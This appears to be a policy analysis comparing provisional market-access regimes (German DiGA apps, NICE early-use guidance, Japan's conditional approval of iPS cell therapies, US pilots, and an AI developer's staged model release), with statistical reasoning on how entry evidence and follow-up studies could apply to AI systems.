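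By the end of 2025, 68 per cent of the provisional apps with a verdict had passed. *Provisional Listing of Digital Healthcare Applications Digas Improves Patients' Access to Healthcare* gives a higher rate of 74 per cent (28 of 38) for listings up to February 2025. If the two counts classify cases in the same way, only six of the next twelve apps passed. Seven apps left the directory in 2025, the most in any year, and one in five of the confirmed apps stayed listed only with a narrower scope than it had started with.

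German app makers have produced stronger follow-up studies than the Japanese companies did. The *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026) from SVDGV, the digital health industry association, cites an analysis in which every permanently listed app had been tested in a randomised controlled trial. Such a trial is easier to run for an app than for a cell therapy, since every user gets the same product and an extra copy costs almost nothing. But participants usually know whether they have the app, which can bias the results, especially for the many apps that treat mental illness, where patients rate their own symptoms.

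Prescriptions continue while the trial runs, and patients who are prescribed the app do not have to join it. Germany therefore collects evidence separately from ordinary use, whereas Japan tries to collect it from everyone who receives the product. The German approach gives a cleaner comparison, but most early users contribute no data to it.

#### The trial year that lasts twenty months

The law provides for a one-year trial. The 34 confirmed apps spent an average of 20 months on the provisional list, according to GKV-Spitzenverband. Only four were confirmed in 12 months or less, and half took 24 months or longer. Levidex, the most expensive app in the directory, took 29 months.

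The worst overrun involved SinCephalea, a migraine app that entered the directory in October 2022. BfArM removed it after 24 months because it had found no proof of a benefit, but a social court's interim order put it back on the provisional list. For more than three years in all, insurers paid the maker's price of 690 euros. The company entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025. The insurers' claims against it may exceed 10 million euros, and they do not expect to recover the money. The app left the directory on 22 January 2026, after a higher court ruled on the case.

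Under German rules, an app without proof should be removed, but BfArM must first decide that the proof is inadequate, and the maker can keep selling while it challenges that decision in court. Japan's conditional approvals expire on a set date without any finding against the product, unless the maker has applied again. An AI regime that relies on a regulator's decision needs a rule on whether sales can continue during an appeal.

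#### What insurers pay for unproven apps

In the first year the maker sets the price, whether or not it has proof. These prices have averaged 544 euros, usually for 90 days of use, and ranged from 119 to 2,077.40 euros. A negotiated price applies from the thirteenth month. For the 40 apps with a negotiated price by the end of 2025, the average price fell from 552 to 227 euros.

Insurers and the maker cannot negotiate a price until the trial has ended, so insurers keep paying the maker's price and claim the difference back later. If an app fails, its price from month 13 usually becomes zero, and the maker must repay everything insurers have paid since then. The maker keeps its income from the first year.

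GKV-Spitzenverband estimates that high early prices have cost insurers 119 million euros more than the average negotiated price would have. Insurers paid 56 million of this in apps' first years and cannot reclaim it. They paid the other 63 million later and can reclaim it in principle. They spent 401 million euros on DiGA in total up to the end of 2025, including only 7.5 million in first-year payments for the 16 failed apps. Free pricing has therefore cost insurers far more than failed products have, and it benefits makers whether or not they have proof.

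The refund rule protects insurers poorly because a small company whose main product has just failed seldom has the money to repay a year of sales. Nine makers had declared themselves insolvent by the end of 2025, and more than 25 million euros in claims over removed apps are at risk. Insurers could avoid the problem by holding back part of the price until the final decision on the app.

These sums also leave out the patients who spent months on an app that may not have helped them. Software can reach many people before anyone knows whether it works. In one year, insurers paid 2.06 million euros for orthopy, a knee-injury app that later failed. At its list price, that would cover about 4,200 courses of use. By comparison, Terumo enrolled 67 HeartSheet patients in eight years.

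In Germany, makers and insurers have agreed price caps for groups of similar apps, with lower caps for provisional apps, which are not yet proven, than for permanent ones. The caps take effect once an app passes 2,000 uses. Apps whose main function relies on AI are exempt, as are those for rare diseases, so the maker of an unproven AI app can avoid a cap that applies to a similar app without AI.

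#### Usage data and the fight over the trial route

Since 1 July 2026, makers have had to record how long and how often patients use their apps. Those with permanent listings must submit their first reports by 15 April 2027. BfArM will publish an app's figures once its maker reports data on at least 200 users in a quarter, according to Covington's *Germany changes rules for digital health applications* (2026). Insurers and makers both expect collecting the data to add paperwork without producing new knowledge.

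They have a point, because how much people use an app does not show whether it helps them. People may open an app every day and get no better, or stop after two weeks because they have recovered. A German prescription does not record the diagnosis, and analyses by individual insurers suggest that a significant share of users do not have the condition the app is for. The new data are useful for identifying apps that patients abandon, but they cannot replace the trial.

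Lawmakers are nevertheless tying money to them. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Digitalverband warnt vor neuen DiGA-Abschlägen* (2026) reports that volume discounts and outcome-based pay take effect in 2027, and that a proposed amendment would cut an app's price by the share of users who stop within 28 days. SVDGV objected to the volume discounts when the draft set them at a minimum of 2 per cent above 3,000 uses a year and 30 per cent above 100,000.

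The insurers want to abolish provisional listing and apply negotiated prices from the first day. They also complain that some makers advertise "clinically confirmed" efficacy while their apps are still on trial. The AOK-Bundesverband, the federation of AOK insurers, repeated the demand for abolition in *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* in August 2026, and the federal chamber of psychotherapists supports it. BVMed, the medical technology association, calls the insurers' account one-sided and objects that the evidence requirements are partly opaque or very high.

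The two demands can be met separately. Negotiating prices from the start would remove most of the excess cost while keeping early access. Abolition would have delayed the 34 confirmed apps by up to 20 months on average, and how much patients would have lost depends on how well the apps work.

### NICE and the AI that looks for fractures

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and technologies to use. In 2022 it began early value assessment, now called early-use guidance, for technologies that could meet an unmet need but lack evidence. NICE recommends the promising ones for use while their makers collect more evidence.

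The devices NICE assesses need separate permission to be sold, and a hospital may buy one that NICE has not recommended. NICE's recommendation comes with a duty to collect evidence, but the maker could sell the product without the recommendation, so NICE can withdraw only its endorsement.

In *Learning While Using*, Wong and McArthur reviewed the twelve assessments that NICE published or updated between June 2025 and June 2026. NICE recommended 41 of the 89 technologies covered for use while evidence is collected. Four of the twelve assessments covered AI or other algorithmic tools for diagnosis, triage or reporting. Only one assessment, of AI that helps read heart ultrasound scans for heart failure, recommended nothing. Common weaknesses in the evidence were a lack of comparative studies, doubt about whether results would hold in the NHS, and unclear effects on costs.

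NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (January 2025) recommends four products, BoneView, Rayvolve, RBfracture and TechCare Alert, and restricts a fifth to research. The software marks suspected fractures for urgent care staff, who make the diagnosis. The companies have two years to produce evidence. They must contact NICE each year to confirm that the work is on course, and NICE may withdraw the guidance if they do not meet the conditions. After the two years, NICE decides whether the NHS can adopt the tools routinely.

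NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures* also lists evidence gaps for the companies to fill and explains what data they should collect, but it suggests an approach and is not a study protocol. The four companies can therefore each design a different study, which would make their products hard to compare. In Japan, companies must agree the design of the follow-up study with PMDA before approval.

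The plan has not yet produced a new recommendation. The two years, counted from publication, end in January 2027. NICE has since moved the guidance to a new series without changing its content. It now says it will review the guidance if new evidence is likely to change the recommendations, which is a weaker commitment than a fixed date. If the companies send nothing, there will be no new evidence to prompt a review, and the recommendation could stand unless NICE uses its power to withdraw it.

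Hospitals have to find the money for these tools themselves. NICE describes the lack of assured funding as one of the biggest barriers to adoption, and in 2026 it started a separate National Healthtech Access Programme, with a mandate that assures funding for selected technologies much as for medicines. For an unproven tool, the lack of assured funding has an advantage, because a hospital that pays from its own budget has a reason to ask whether the tool is worth the cost. However, few hospitals could run a study large enough to find out.

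### Japan's two-stage approval for software

In late 2023 MHLW set out a two-stage approval process for medical software. A maker first obtains approval for a claim that its limited evidence can support, then collects clinical evidence while the software is in use and applies for a broader claim. It might first win approval for the claim that its program measures a feature on a scan, and later for the claim that doctors who use the measurement diagnose a disease more accurately.

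The main difference from conditional approval is that the first approval covers less than the maker eventually wants to claim. HeartSheet went on sale as a treatment for heart failure while Terumo still had to prove that it worked. The maker of a program with first-stage approval should claim only what it has already supported with evidence. Doctors may still ignore the distinction and act on the program's measurement as if it had been shown to improve care.

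Since 2024 patients in Japan have been able to pay for first-stage software themselves while public insurance covers the rest of their treatment. Unlike German insurers, Japanese insurers therefore don't have to pay for an unproven product, but patients who cannot afford it go without.

Nothing forces the maker to reach the second stage, so it can stay at the first if it is content with the narrow claim. This does little harm if the claim is true and users understand it.

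### Exemptions in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced its TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) pilot in December 2025. It planned to choose up to about ten makers of digital health devices in each of four areas: muscle and joint problems, mental health, and two groups of heart, kidney and metabolic conditions. The FDA may choose not to enforce certain requirements for these makers, including authorisation before sale, while they collect and report data on how the devices perform.

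The pilot works together with ACCESS, a payment scheme in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Under ACCESS, Medicare pays care organisations that use technology to manage chronic disease, and ties the payments to results such as lower blood pressure. This partly addresses the German problem, because an organisation earns less if its patients do not improve.

But patients can improve for reasons other than the device. Doctors tend to enrol people whose blood pressure is unusually high that day, and their next reading will on average be lower even without treatment. TEMPO could still produce proof if the FDA required comparisons from participating makers, or if a maker used the data in an application for ordinary authorisation. The FDA set no common date for either at launch.

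Utah has gone further by letting AI act without a doctor. Under a 2024 law, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign agreements that relax specific state rules for a company, initially for 12 months. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot with Doctronic, a health company whose AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes opioid painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Patients pay four dollars for each renewal.

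Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system renews prescriptions in that class by itself. This entry test checks the task the system will perform, but the sample is small. If the doctors find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or 1,200 mistakes in 100,000 renewals.

Doctronic had also reported that its AI agreed with doctors on the treatment plan in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent care cases. Urgent care differs from renewing a familiar drug, and agreement with doctors is an indirect measure of whether patients stay on the right medicine without harm. The pilot's likely benefit is that fewer people run out of their tablets. To show this, Utah would have to compare patients in the pilot with similar patients who renew in the usual way, and the pilot could end without that comparison.

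### Staged access run by developers

Companies that build general-purpose AI decide for themselves who gets a new model and when. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a large increase in its hacking ability. These organisations were to use it to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model, according to the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

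For this step, Anthropic had to judge whether the safeguards would stop enough misuse, but nobody had to show that the model benefited its users. That is a reasonable priority for a model that can attack computer systems, but it makes staged access different from Japan's conditional approval, in which regulators accept uncertainty about benefit after a check on harm. Anthropic limited access because of the possible harm and left customers to find out whether the model benefited them.

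In June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The review supports the decision to restrict the model in April, but it does not bear on the decision to open a similar one in June, which depended on how well the safeguards worked.

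The restricted stage could not settle that either, because the organisations in Project Glasswing had strong reasons to use the model defensively, and the safeguards have to work against people who want to use it for attacks. The public also received a different model from the one those organisations had used. Japan requires a separate application for each new product, and even for using an existing product to treat a new disease.

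In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This policy is stricter than Japan's in one respect, because a model stays restricted until its filters are adequate, whereas an unproven therapy stays on sale until its deadline. But Anthropic chooses, runs and judges the test itself, and it can change the condition at any time.

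## Deciding what may enter early, and on what evidence

Rules for provisional deployment must specify which uses may start without proof of benefit and how much evidence developers must show first. MHLW gives four reasons for letting cell and gene therapies onto the market early: the illness may be grave, patients may lack a good alternative, there may be too few patients for a large trial, and the products vary. Three AI systems can serve as test cases for how well these reasons apply to software: a diagnostic aid in an understaffed clinic, a chatbot for people with depression or anxiety, and an autonomous agent that can read and change records in a company's systems.

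### Grave illness and missing alternatives

Patients with a grave illness may die or lose abilities for good before a large trial ends, which is the argument for early approval. That argument also assumes that a useless treatment would do them little harm, which is doubtful for some cell therapies. To implant ReHeart, for example, surgeons open the chest between the ribs, and the patient then takes three immunosuppressants for 90 days.

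For the diagnostic aid, the strength of this argument depends on the disease. If a clinic has nobody to read chest X-rays, patients can die because their tuberculosis is found late. But the software reads the X-rays of everyone who comes in, and a patient it wrongly clears may stop looking for help. The chatbot's users in most danger, such as those thinking of suicide, are also the ones a bad reply could harm most, so the severity of their illness is a reason to ask for more evidence. The agent treats nobody, and if the company waits, it loses some savings.

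MHLW approved Amchepry for patients whose movement problems persist despite drugs such as levodopa (Sumitomo Pharma, 2026). These patients have alternatives, such as electrodes implanted in the brain or a pump that delivers levodopa continuously. The company argued that these devices need upkeep and carry their own risks, and it also had in mind patients who had not yet reached the stage of considering them. PMDA accepted this. If "no alternative" can mean that the existing alternatives have drawbacks, almost any buyer of an AI system could meet that condition.

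The diagnostic aid has the best claim here. If a clinic's X-rays go unread for three weeks, the software has to improve on a late reading, which is easier than matching a specialist. A regulator should still check whether the clinic could pay a radiologist elsewhere to read the images. Some of the chatbot's users would otherwise wait months for a therapist. Others already have one or could use an app with proven benefit, and a chatbot open to everyone serves both groups. Employees already do the agent's work, and an agent that only drafts changes for an employee to approve would also bring part of the benefit at much lower risk.

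### Few patients and a variable product

Rare diseases make trials slow, but trials can also be small when the disease is common. About 250,000 people in Japan have Parkinson's disease, according to News On Japan's *First Parkinson's Patient Receives iPS Cell Treatment at Kyoto University Hospital*, yet Amchepry's trial had seven patients. A team can treat only as many people as it can grow cells for and operate on.

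Software makers seldom lack participants for a trial. Suppose that half of people with mild depression recover within three months without a chatbot, and 55 per cent recover with one. A randomised trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. A service with 100,000 users could recruit them in weeks and have an answer within the year, which weakens the case for early entry. Diagnostic aids for rare conditions are an exception, since even a large hospital may see only a few cases a year. An AI agent performs thousands of tasks, but its worst failures, such as deleting a customer database, may be too rare to show up in a short trial.

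Japan's remaining reason is that living cells vary from batch to batch. Every user of a program gets the same copy, but its answers can still vary with the wording of a question, the make of the X-ray machine or plain chance. A developer can measure much of this variation before anyone relies on the system. It can run the same case through the diagnostic aid a hundred times, or have the agent repeat a task on a copy of the company's systems. No surgeon can transplant the same cells into the same patient a hundred times. Variability is therefore a poor reason to accept thin evidence for AI. (A new version of the model raises a separate problem, because results for the old version may not hold for it.)

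### Who is exposed, and who agreed to it

Early entry for a cell therapy puts few people at risk, and they can agree to it. Cuorips, the maker of ReHeart, plans to treat 75 patients, and Sumitomo Pharma plans to treat 35, according to Adnkronos' *Japan OKs World’s 1st iPS Cell Treatments* (2026). ReHeart's Japanese label, Cuorips' *RiHEART* (2026), requires doctors to explain in writing that the clinical results are limited and the approval is conditional, and to obtain written consent. AI systems can affect far more people, including some who never chose to use them.

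| Product | People exposed in early use | Others it could harm | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReHeart, Amchepry | 75 and 35 planned | Hardly anyone | The patient |
| Diagnostic aid | Everyone the clinic scans | Patients who wait longer behind false alarms | The clinic, and the patient if told |
| Mental health chatbot | Anyone with a phone | Family, or others near a user in crisis | The user, usually by accepting terms of use |
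| Agent in company systems | The staff of one company at first | Customers and suppliers whose records it handles | The company |

The number of people exposed can matter more than the quality of the safety evidence. None of the eight patients in ReHeart's trial died during it, but at 95 per cent confidence the true death rate over a year could still be as high as 31 per cent, or 23 deaths among the 75 planned patients. If a developer tested a chatbot on 3,000 people and found no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm would be unlikely to exceed 0.1 per cent. At that rate, however, 1,000 people in a million would be seriously harmed.

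Surgery and cell production limit the number of patients exposed to an unproven cell therapy, even without a rule. For software, the regulator has to set the limit, for example by admitting ten clinics in the first year and more as evidence comes in.

A limit on numbers does not solve the problem of consent. The adverse effects and benefits that Japanese regulators weigh for a therapy fall mainly on the same patient. A company that gives an agent access to its systems collects the savings, while a leak would hurt customers who have never heard of the agent. A patient's right to accept a poor gamble does not entitle a company to accept one for its customers. An agent's maker should therefore have to show before entry that it can contain harm to outsiders, for instance by keeping customer data out of the agent's reach and letting staff undo every change.

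Japan's reasons for conditional approval best support early entry for the diagnostic aid, provided the clinic really has nobody to read its scans. They give weak support to the chatbot and almost none to the agent, although a company might still reasonably try an agent where mistakes are easy to reverse.

### What "predicted to work" means

The statute does not define what it means to predict an effect. In its 2024 guidance, MHLW recommends a trial with a clinically meaningful endpoint, a plan to limit assessor bias and a statistical criterion for success. It encourages developers to agree on these with PMDA in advance. The guidance's sample-size tables use a two-sided significance level of 10 per cent and a power of 80 per cent. The guidance is not binding, and MHLW says the tables are for reference.

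Power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of the assumed size if the effect exists. The significance level is the risk of finding a difference by chance when there is none. A two-sided level covers differences in both directions, so a useless product has about a 5 per cent chance of passing by looking better than the comparison. Investigators in a confirmatory trial normally accept half that risk.

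The relaxed significance level only modestly reduces the number of patients a trial needs. Suppose that 20 per cent of patients recover without the product and the developer hopes for 50 per cent with it. At MHLW's level, a trial needs about 29 patients in each of two groups, compared with 36 at the usual level. Dropping the control group reduces the number far more. MHLW also gives sample sizes for single-arm trials, which compare the response rate with a fixed threshold, and in the same example 17 patients would be enough.

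The reliability of a single-arm trial depends on its threshold, the recovery rate assumed without the product. With 17 patients and a threshold of 20 per cent, the product passes if at least seven recover. If the threshold is right, a useless product passes about one time in 26. If the true rate without the product is 40 per cent, perhaps because the investigators chose healthier patients or because rehabilitation helped, a useless product passes 55 per cent of the time, although the stated significance level is still 10 per cent.

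Developers can also argue from trials that they did not design to predict efficacy. When regulators judge such results in retrospect, MHLW has them consider the rarity and severity of the disease and the lack of good treatments as well. It lists five situations in which a developer can open the discussion:

- Some treated patients did better than the natural course of the disease would suggest, even after allowance for spontaneous recovery and rehabilitation.
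- Patients with a rapidly fatal disease lived longer than such patients usually do.
- A biomarker, a measurable sign in the body, changed in a way that should go with clinical benefit.
- The treatment involves surgery, and surgeons needed trial and error to work out the method, but the results were still meaningful.
- Patients benefited despite having a progressive, irreversible disease that eventually stops responding to drugs.

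In every case the developer needs "a certain degree" of clinically meaningful information, but MHLW sets no minimum. This route also mixes the question of how likely a treatment is to work with the question of how much doubt to accept. The severity of a disease is a good reason to accept more doubt, but it does not make the treatment more likely to work. A regulator for AI could answer the questions separately, first estimating the chance that a system helps and then deciding how low a chance it would accept in a clinic without a doctor.

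### ReHeart: eight patients

The investigators began the uncontrolled trials of ReHeart and Amchepry in 2019 and 2018, years before MHLW issued the guidance.

ReHeart, spelled RiHEART in PMDA's English documents, consists of sheets of heart-muscle cells grown from a donor's iPS cells. Cuorips, a company that grew out of Osaka University, expects the sheets to release substances that improve the patient's own heart muscle. The trial's primary endpoint was the number of patients whose left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF) had improved on ultrasound after 26 weeks. According to PMDA's review report, LVEF had risen by at least five percentage points in two patients, fallen by more than five in three, and changed less in the other three. CT scans, which are generally more precise, did not confirm either improvement. The ultrasound results were also unreliable because the image quality was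 rated "poor" in 15 of the 24 videos.

HeartSheet had entered on similarly weak LVEF results. Cuorips argued that LVEF can miss a real benefit, because bypass surgery patients in an earlier trial had lived longer than the controls, although their LVEF had not improved more. PMDA agreed and looked at eight measures after 52 weeks. All eight patients had improved by at least one class on the standard four-class scale of heart-failure symptoms. Four had raised their peak oxygen uptake during exercise by 10 per cent or more, and four could walk at least 45 metres further in six minutes, but only two did both. PMDA gave particular weight to oxygen uptake, which is linked to survival. It argued that it could judge the results without a control group because dead heart muscle does not recover by itself.

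Patients can improve without new heart muscle, however. PMDA noted that rehabilitation, changes to other heart drugs and patients' motivation on the day could have affected the exercise results. If such factors alone gave each patient a one-in-four chance of a 10 per cent gain in oxygen uptake, at least four of eight patients would show that gain in about one trial in nine. With eight measures to choose from, a good result on at least one is even more likely. Blood levels of BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain, were higher a year after the operation than before it in six of the eight patients. PMDA considered the increases minor because everyone's symptoms had improved, but the patients knew they had received the sheets, which could have influenced the symptoms they reported.

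After a year, a committee of three specialists counted all eight patients as responders. One patient had shown no improvement in heart function or exercise capacity, but the investigator reasoned that he might still have responded, since the disease normally gets worse. PMDA urged caution about this classification. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Japan gives first-ever approval to regenerative medicine products using iPS cells* (2026) reported that all eight had fewer symptoms and better heart function, but in the CT scans on which PMDA relied, LVEF had improved in only two.

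Five of the eight patients had a total of ten serious adverse events. The investigators attributed none of them to ReHeart, but PMDA could not rule out a link between the product and a blood clot in the heart and two infections. PMDA concluded that ReHeart "is expected to have some efficacy" and that its safety was acceptable, and it required further evaluation after launch.

Public insurance has covered ReHeart since 1 September 2026, at 53.2 million yen per patient, according to Japan Today's *1st public insurance-covered iPS heart sheet surgery conducted in Japan*. For the 75 planned patients, that comes to about four billion yen. Insurers will pay most of it because Japan caps what patients pay.

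### Amchepry: seven patients

Parkinson's disease destroys nerve cells that make dopamine, a chemical the brain needs to control movement. Surgeons inject Amchepry, which consists of immature dopamine-producing cells grown from a donor's iPS cells, into both sides of the brain. Kyoto University Hospital ran the trial mainly to test safety. Seven patients received the cells, and the investigators analysed efficacy in six. They excluded the first patient because they had treated the two sides of that patient's brain in separate operations.

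The most convincing result came from brain scans with a tracer that measures the capacity to make dopamine, because patients' hopes are unlikely to change a scan. PMDA reports that after two years, the readings in the treated area had risen in five of the six patients.

The results on movement are less clear. Doctors scored the patients after a break from their medication, on a scale where higher scores mean worse symptoms. Four of the six improved by at least five points, the investigators' predefined threshold for a marked response, and the other two got worse. Of those four, only one also spent more of the day with symptoms under control and reported fewer problems with daily activities. Sumitomo Pharma replied that the trial restricted changes in medication, which affects both measures, and that patients' ratings often differ from doctors'. PMDA found this understandable but wants the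 company to check the effect on daily life after launch.

Brain surgery can also improve patients' movement even if no cells are implanted. Sumitomo Pharma cited an analysis of nine studies in which some patients had sham surgery. About a year later, the sham groups had improved by 4.3 points on average, and in one study the sham group was still 8.2 points better after two years. PMDA noted that three of the six Amchepry patients had improved by more than 8.2 points, and took this as a sign of efficacy. This is weak evidence, because 8.2 points was the sham group's average, so sham surgery alone might produce a larger improvement in about half of patients. The six improved by 9.5 points on average, barely more than that sham group. But a different sham group got 8.4 points worse over two years, and one Amchepry patient improved by 32 points, which is hard to attribute to surgery alone.

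Sumitomo Pharma said it had no control group because sham surgery raises ethical concerns, stopping medication for the tests burdens patients, and few patients would enrol when Japan already subsidises their ordinary care. These are real difficulties, but the company's evidence on placebo effects came from researchers who had run trials with sham surgery.

The follow-up study will not have a control group either. In the draft plan, doctors at six to ten hospitals treat 30 patients aged 65 or under and five older ones, and follow them for 96 weeks. The company set a threshold of four points' worsening for the younger group, based on the natural course of the disease. Amchepry succeeds if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the average change is better than this threshold. With 30 patients and the spread of results the company assumes, an average improvement of a little over three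 points would be enough.

That is less than the 4.3 points in the sham groups, although researchers measured those on an older version of the scale and after a shorter time. If the surgery had that effect and the cells had none, the study would succeed more than half the time. The test for the five older patients, which applies only if the younger group succeeds, is even looser. Their average only has to be better than a 2.5-point worsening, so they would pass about half the time if they followed the expected natural course.

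Surgeons in Kyoto treated the first patient after approval in early October 2026. News On Japan reported that the company's president, Toru Kimura, promised a company-wide effort to finish the study and win full approval, and that the company expects to treat all 35 patients by about 2029.

### Critics and replies

Scientists had objected to Japan's approach long before these two products. A 2015 *Nature* editorial, *Stem the tide*, complained that Japan was making patients pay for clinical trials. In *Downgrading of regulation in regenerative medicine* (2019), Sipp and Sleeboom-Faulkner treated Japan as part of an international trend towards weaker rules on cell therapies, driven partly by competition between countries. *Nature* asked ten specialists about the small trial behind Stemirac, and they questioned the therapy's efficacy and safety, according to Endpoints News' *A stem cell therapy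 preps debut in Japanese market*. *Too little, too soon*, a later paper by David Cyranoski and colleagues, concluded that the law had put therapies of questionable safety and efficacy on the market, according to a summary by ASHBi (2023), Cyranoski's research institute at Kyoto University.

After the 2026 approvals, Hiroshi Kawaguchi, an orthopaedic surgeon in Chiba, called the evidence "very limited", citing the handful of patients, the follow-up of one to two years and the lack of randomised controls, BioNews reported. He also told Medical News Today that only long-term monitoring could detect tumours, chronic immune reactions or a gradual loss of the transplanted cells' function. *Japan panel OK's 2 iPS cell therapies despite little data* (2026), published on the stem-cell scientist Paul Knoepfler's blog, warned that serious harm from products sold too early could damage the whole field.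 Shinya Yamanaka, who welcomed the approvals, also asked for safety and effectiveness to be confirmed in many more patients.

Yoshiki Yui, a cardiologist at Kyoto University, raised a more basic problem in an earlier debate about iPS-cell treatment of the heart, telling reporters that without a controlled trial "we won't know if it works or not". A ministry spokesperson answered that the system was sufficient because researchers must still show that a treatment works after it is approved for sale, according to Scientific American. The developers of ReHeart and Amchepry similarly argue that approval allows them to evaluate the treatments more broadly, according to The Medicine Maker.

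As with Stemirac, this reply depends on the quality of the follow-up study. Amchepry's may not settle the matter, because neither it nor the entry trial can separate the effect of the cells from that of the surgery. Kyodo News' *Japan gov't panel approves 2 iPS-derived drugs in global first* (2026) also confused what remains to be proved. It reported that the products could be used without restrictions if they were later deemed safe, although they mainly lack proof of efficacy.

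### What a low bar lets in

The effect of an entry test depends on what share of the candidates work. If that share is p, and the test passes a share a of the effective products and a share b of the ineffective ones, the share of entrants that work is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate products work. A strict test with 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent chance of passing a useless product, as in MHLW's tables, admits 8 effective and 4.5 useless products on average. A loose test that passes 90 per cent of effective products and half of the useless ones admits 9 effective and 45 useless products. In the last two rows of the table, every admitted product must also pass a follow-up study, with the same power and error rate as the strict test, to stay on the market.

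| Out of 100 candidates, 10 of which work | Strict entry test | Loose entry test |
|---|---|---|
| Effective products admitted | 8 | 9 |
| Useless products admitted | 4.5 | 45 |
| Share of entrants that work | 64% | 17% |
| Effective products confirmed after follow-up | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Share of confirmed products that work | 97% | 76% |

The loose test admits one effective product that the strict test would have missed, but patients also use about 40 more ineffective products while the follow-up runs. Companies have to recruit for and complete 54 follow-up studies instead of 12 or 13. Even after good follow-up studies, about a quarter of the confirmed products do not work, so a confirmation deserves less trust when the entry evidence was weak.

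The 10 per cent figure is an assumption, and nobody knows the true share for cell therapies or for AI systems. If half of the candidates worked, 64 per cent of the products admitted by the loose test would be effective, the same share as under the strict test when one in ten works. A regulator could therefore accept a looser test for a type of product with a good record, such as software that measures a feature on a scan, and require a stricter one where most earlier attempts have failed.

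A single-arm trial that looks like a strict test can be a loose one without anyone noticing. The 17-patient trial described earlier is strict if its threshold is right, but that threshold is too low if patients recover without treatment more often than the developer assumed.

### Simulated cases and benchmarks as entry evidence

An AI developer seldom has a small trial in patients to offer at entry, and usually has test scores instead. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reported a study, published in *Science*, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system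 scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

This is better evidence than ReHeart or Amchepry had in one respect, because it directly compares the system with the doctors it might assist. It supports a prediction that the system will often name the right diagnosis when somebody collects the information it requests. A clinic with too few staff may not collect that information, and patients leave things out. A nurse also has to notice the answer and find a doctor who can treat the disease. The study resembles Amchepry's brain scans, which were encouraging about the mechanism even though daily life clearly improved for only one of the six patients.

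The proportion of people who are ill also differs between test cases and a clinic's patients. Suppose a diagnostic aid detects 90 per cent of people with a disease and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of people without it. If half the test cases have the disease, nine out of ten alarms are right. In a clinic where one patient in a hundred has it, only about one alarm in twelve is right, and the staff must check the other eleven. This is the same formula as for the share of entrants that work, with sick patients in place of effective products.

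Benchmarks can also hide unreliable performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

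The single-try score predicts how often one answer will be right on questions like these. The consistency score is closer to what a clinic needs, because staff will give the software the same kind of case every day and learn whether to trust it. Questions built from earlier failures probably make models look less reliable than they are on routine work. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about diagnostic aids that read images themselves, since vision was the weakest point. An agent that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and never catches its own mistakes completes a 20-step task without an error only 54 per cent of the time.

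Developers of AI can often improve this evidence without putting anyone at risk, which makers of cell therapies cannot do. A clinic can run a diagnostic aid silently for a few months, recording its answers on real patients without showing them to staff, then compare those answers with the final diagnoses. A company can let an agent work on a copy of its systems and count the changes that employees would have had to reverse. A chatbot is harder to test this way because users' replies depend on what it has just written, so its developer would need supervised volunteers. A silent run measures accuracy on the clinic's own patients, at the real rate of disease. It cannot show whether patients do better once staff act on the answers, so the follow-up study has to measure that.

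## Designing a follow-up study that can give an answer

A follow-up study has to measure whether people do better with a product than they would without it. This is harder once the product is on sale, because patients and doctors decide who gets it. The comparison group often comes from other hospitals or earlier years. Patients know which treatment they had, and the doctors who judge the results usually know too. Any of these problems can make a useless product look effective or hide a real benefit.

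Elevidys, the gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that Japan approved conditionally in 2025, shows how much a control group can change a treatment's apparent benefit. Its manufacturer, Sarepta Therapeutics, ran a placebo-controlled trial and scored patients' movement on a 34-point scale. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that treated patients improved by 2.6 points and patients on placebo by 1.9. Without the placebo group, the therapy might have appeared to cause the full 2.6-point improvement. Its benefit over placebo was 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant.

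### How healthier patients mimic a benefit

Suppose a product does nothing, and 60 per cent of patients with mild disease recover anyway, compared with 20 per cent of those with severe disease. Surgeons prefer to operate on people strong enough to cope, so mild disease is more common among treated patients than untreated ones.

| | 100 treated patients | 100 external controls |
|---|---|---|
| Mild disease | 70 | 40 |
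| Severe disease | 30 | 60 |
| Expected recoveries | 48 | 36 |

The product appears to raise the recovery rate by 12 percentage points. Recruiting more patients makes the error worse, because the study becomes more likely to show a statistically significant benefit. At the usual 5 per cent level, it would show one 80 per cent of the time with about 260 patients in each group, and almost always with 1,000 in each group.

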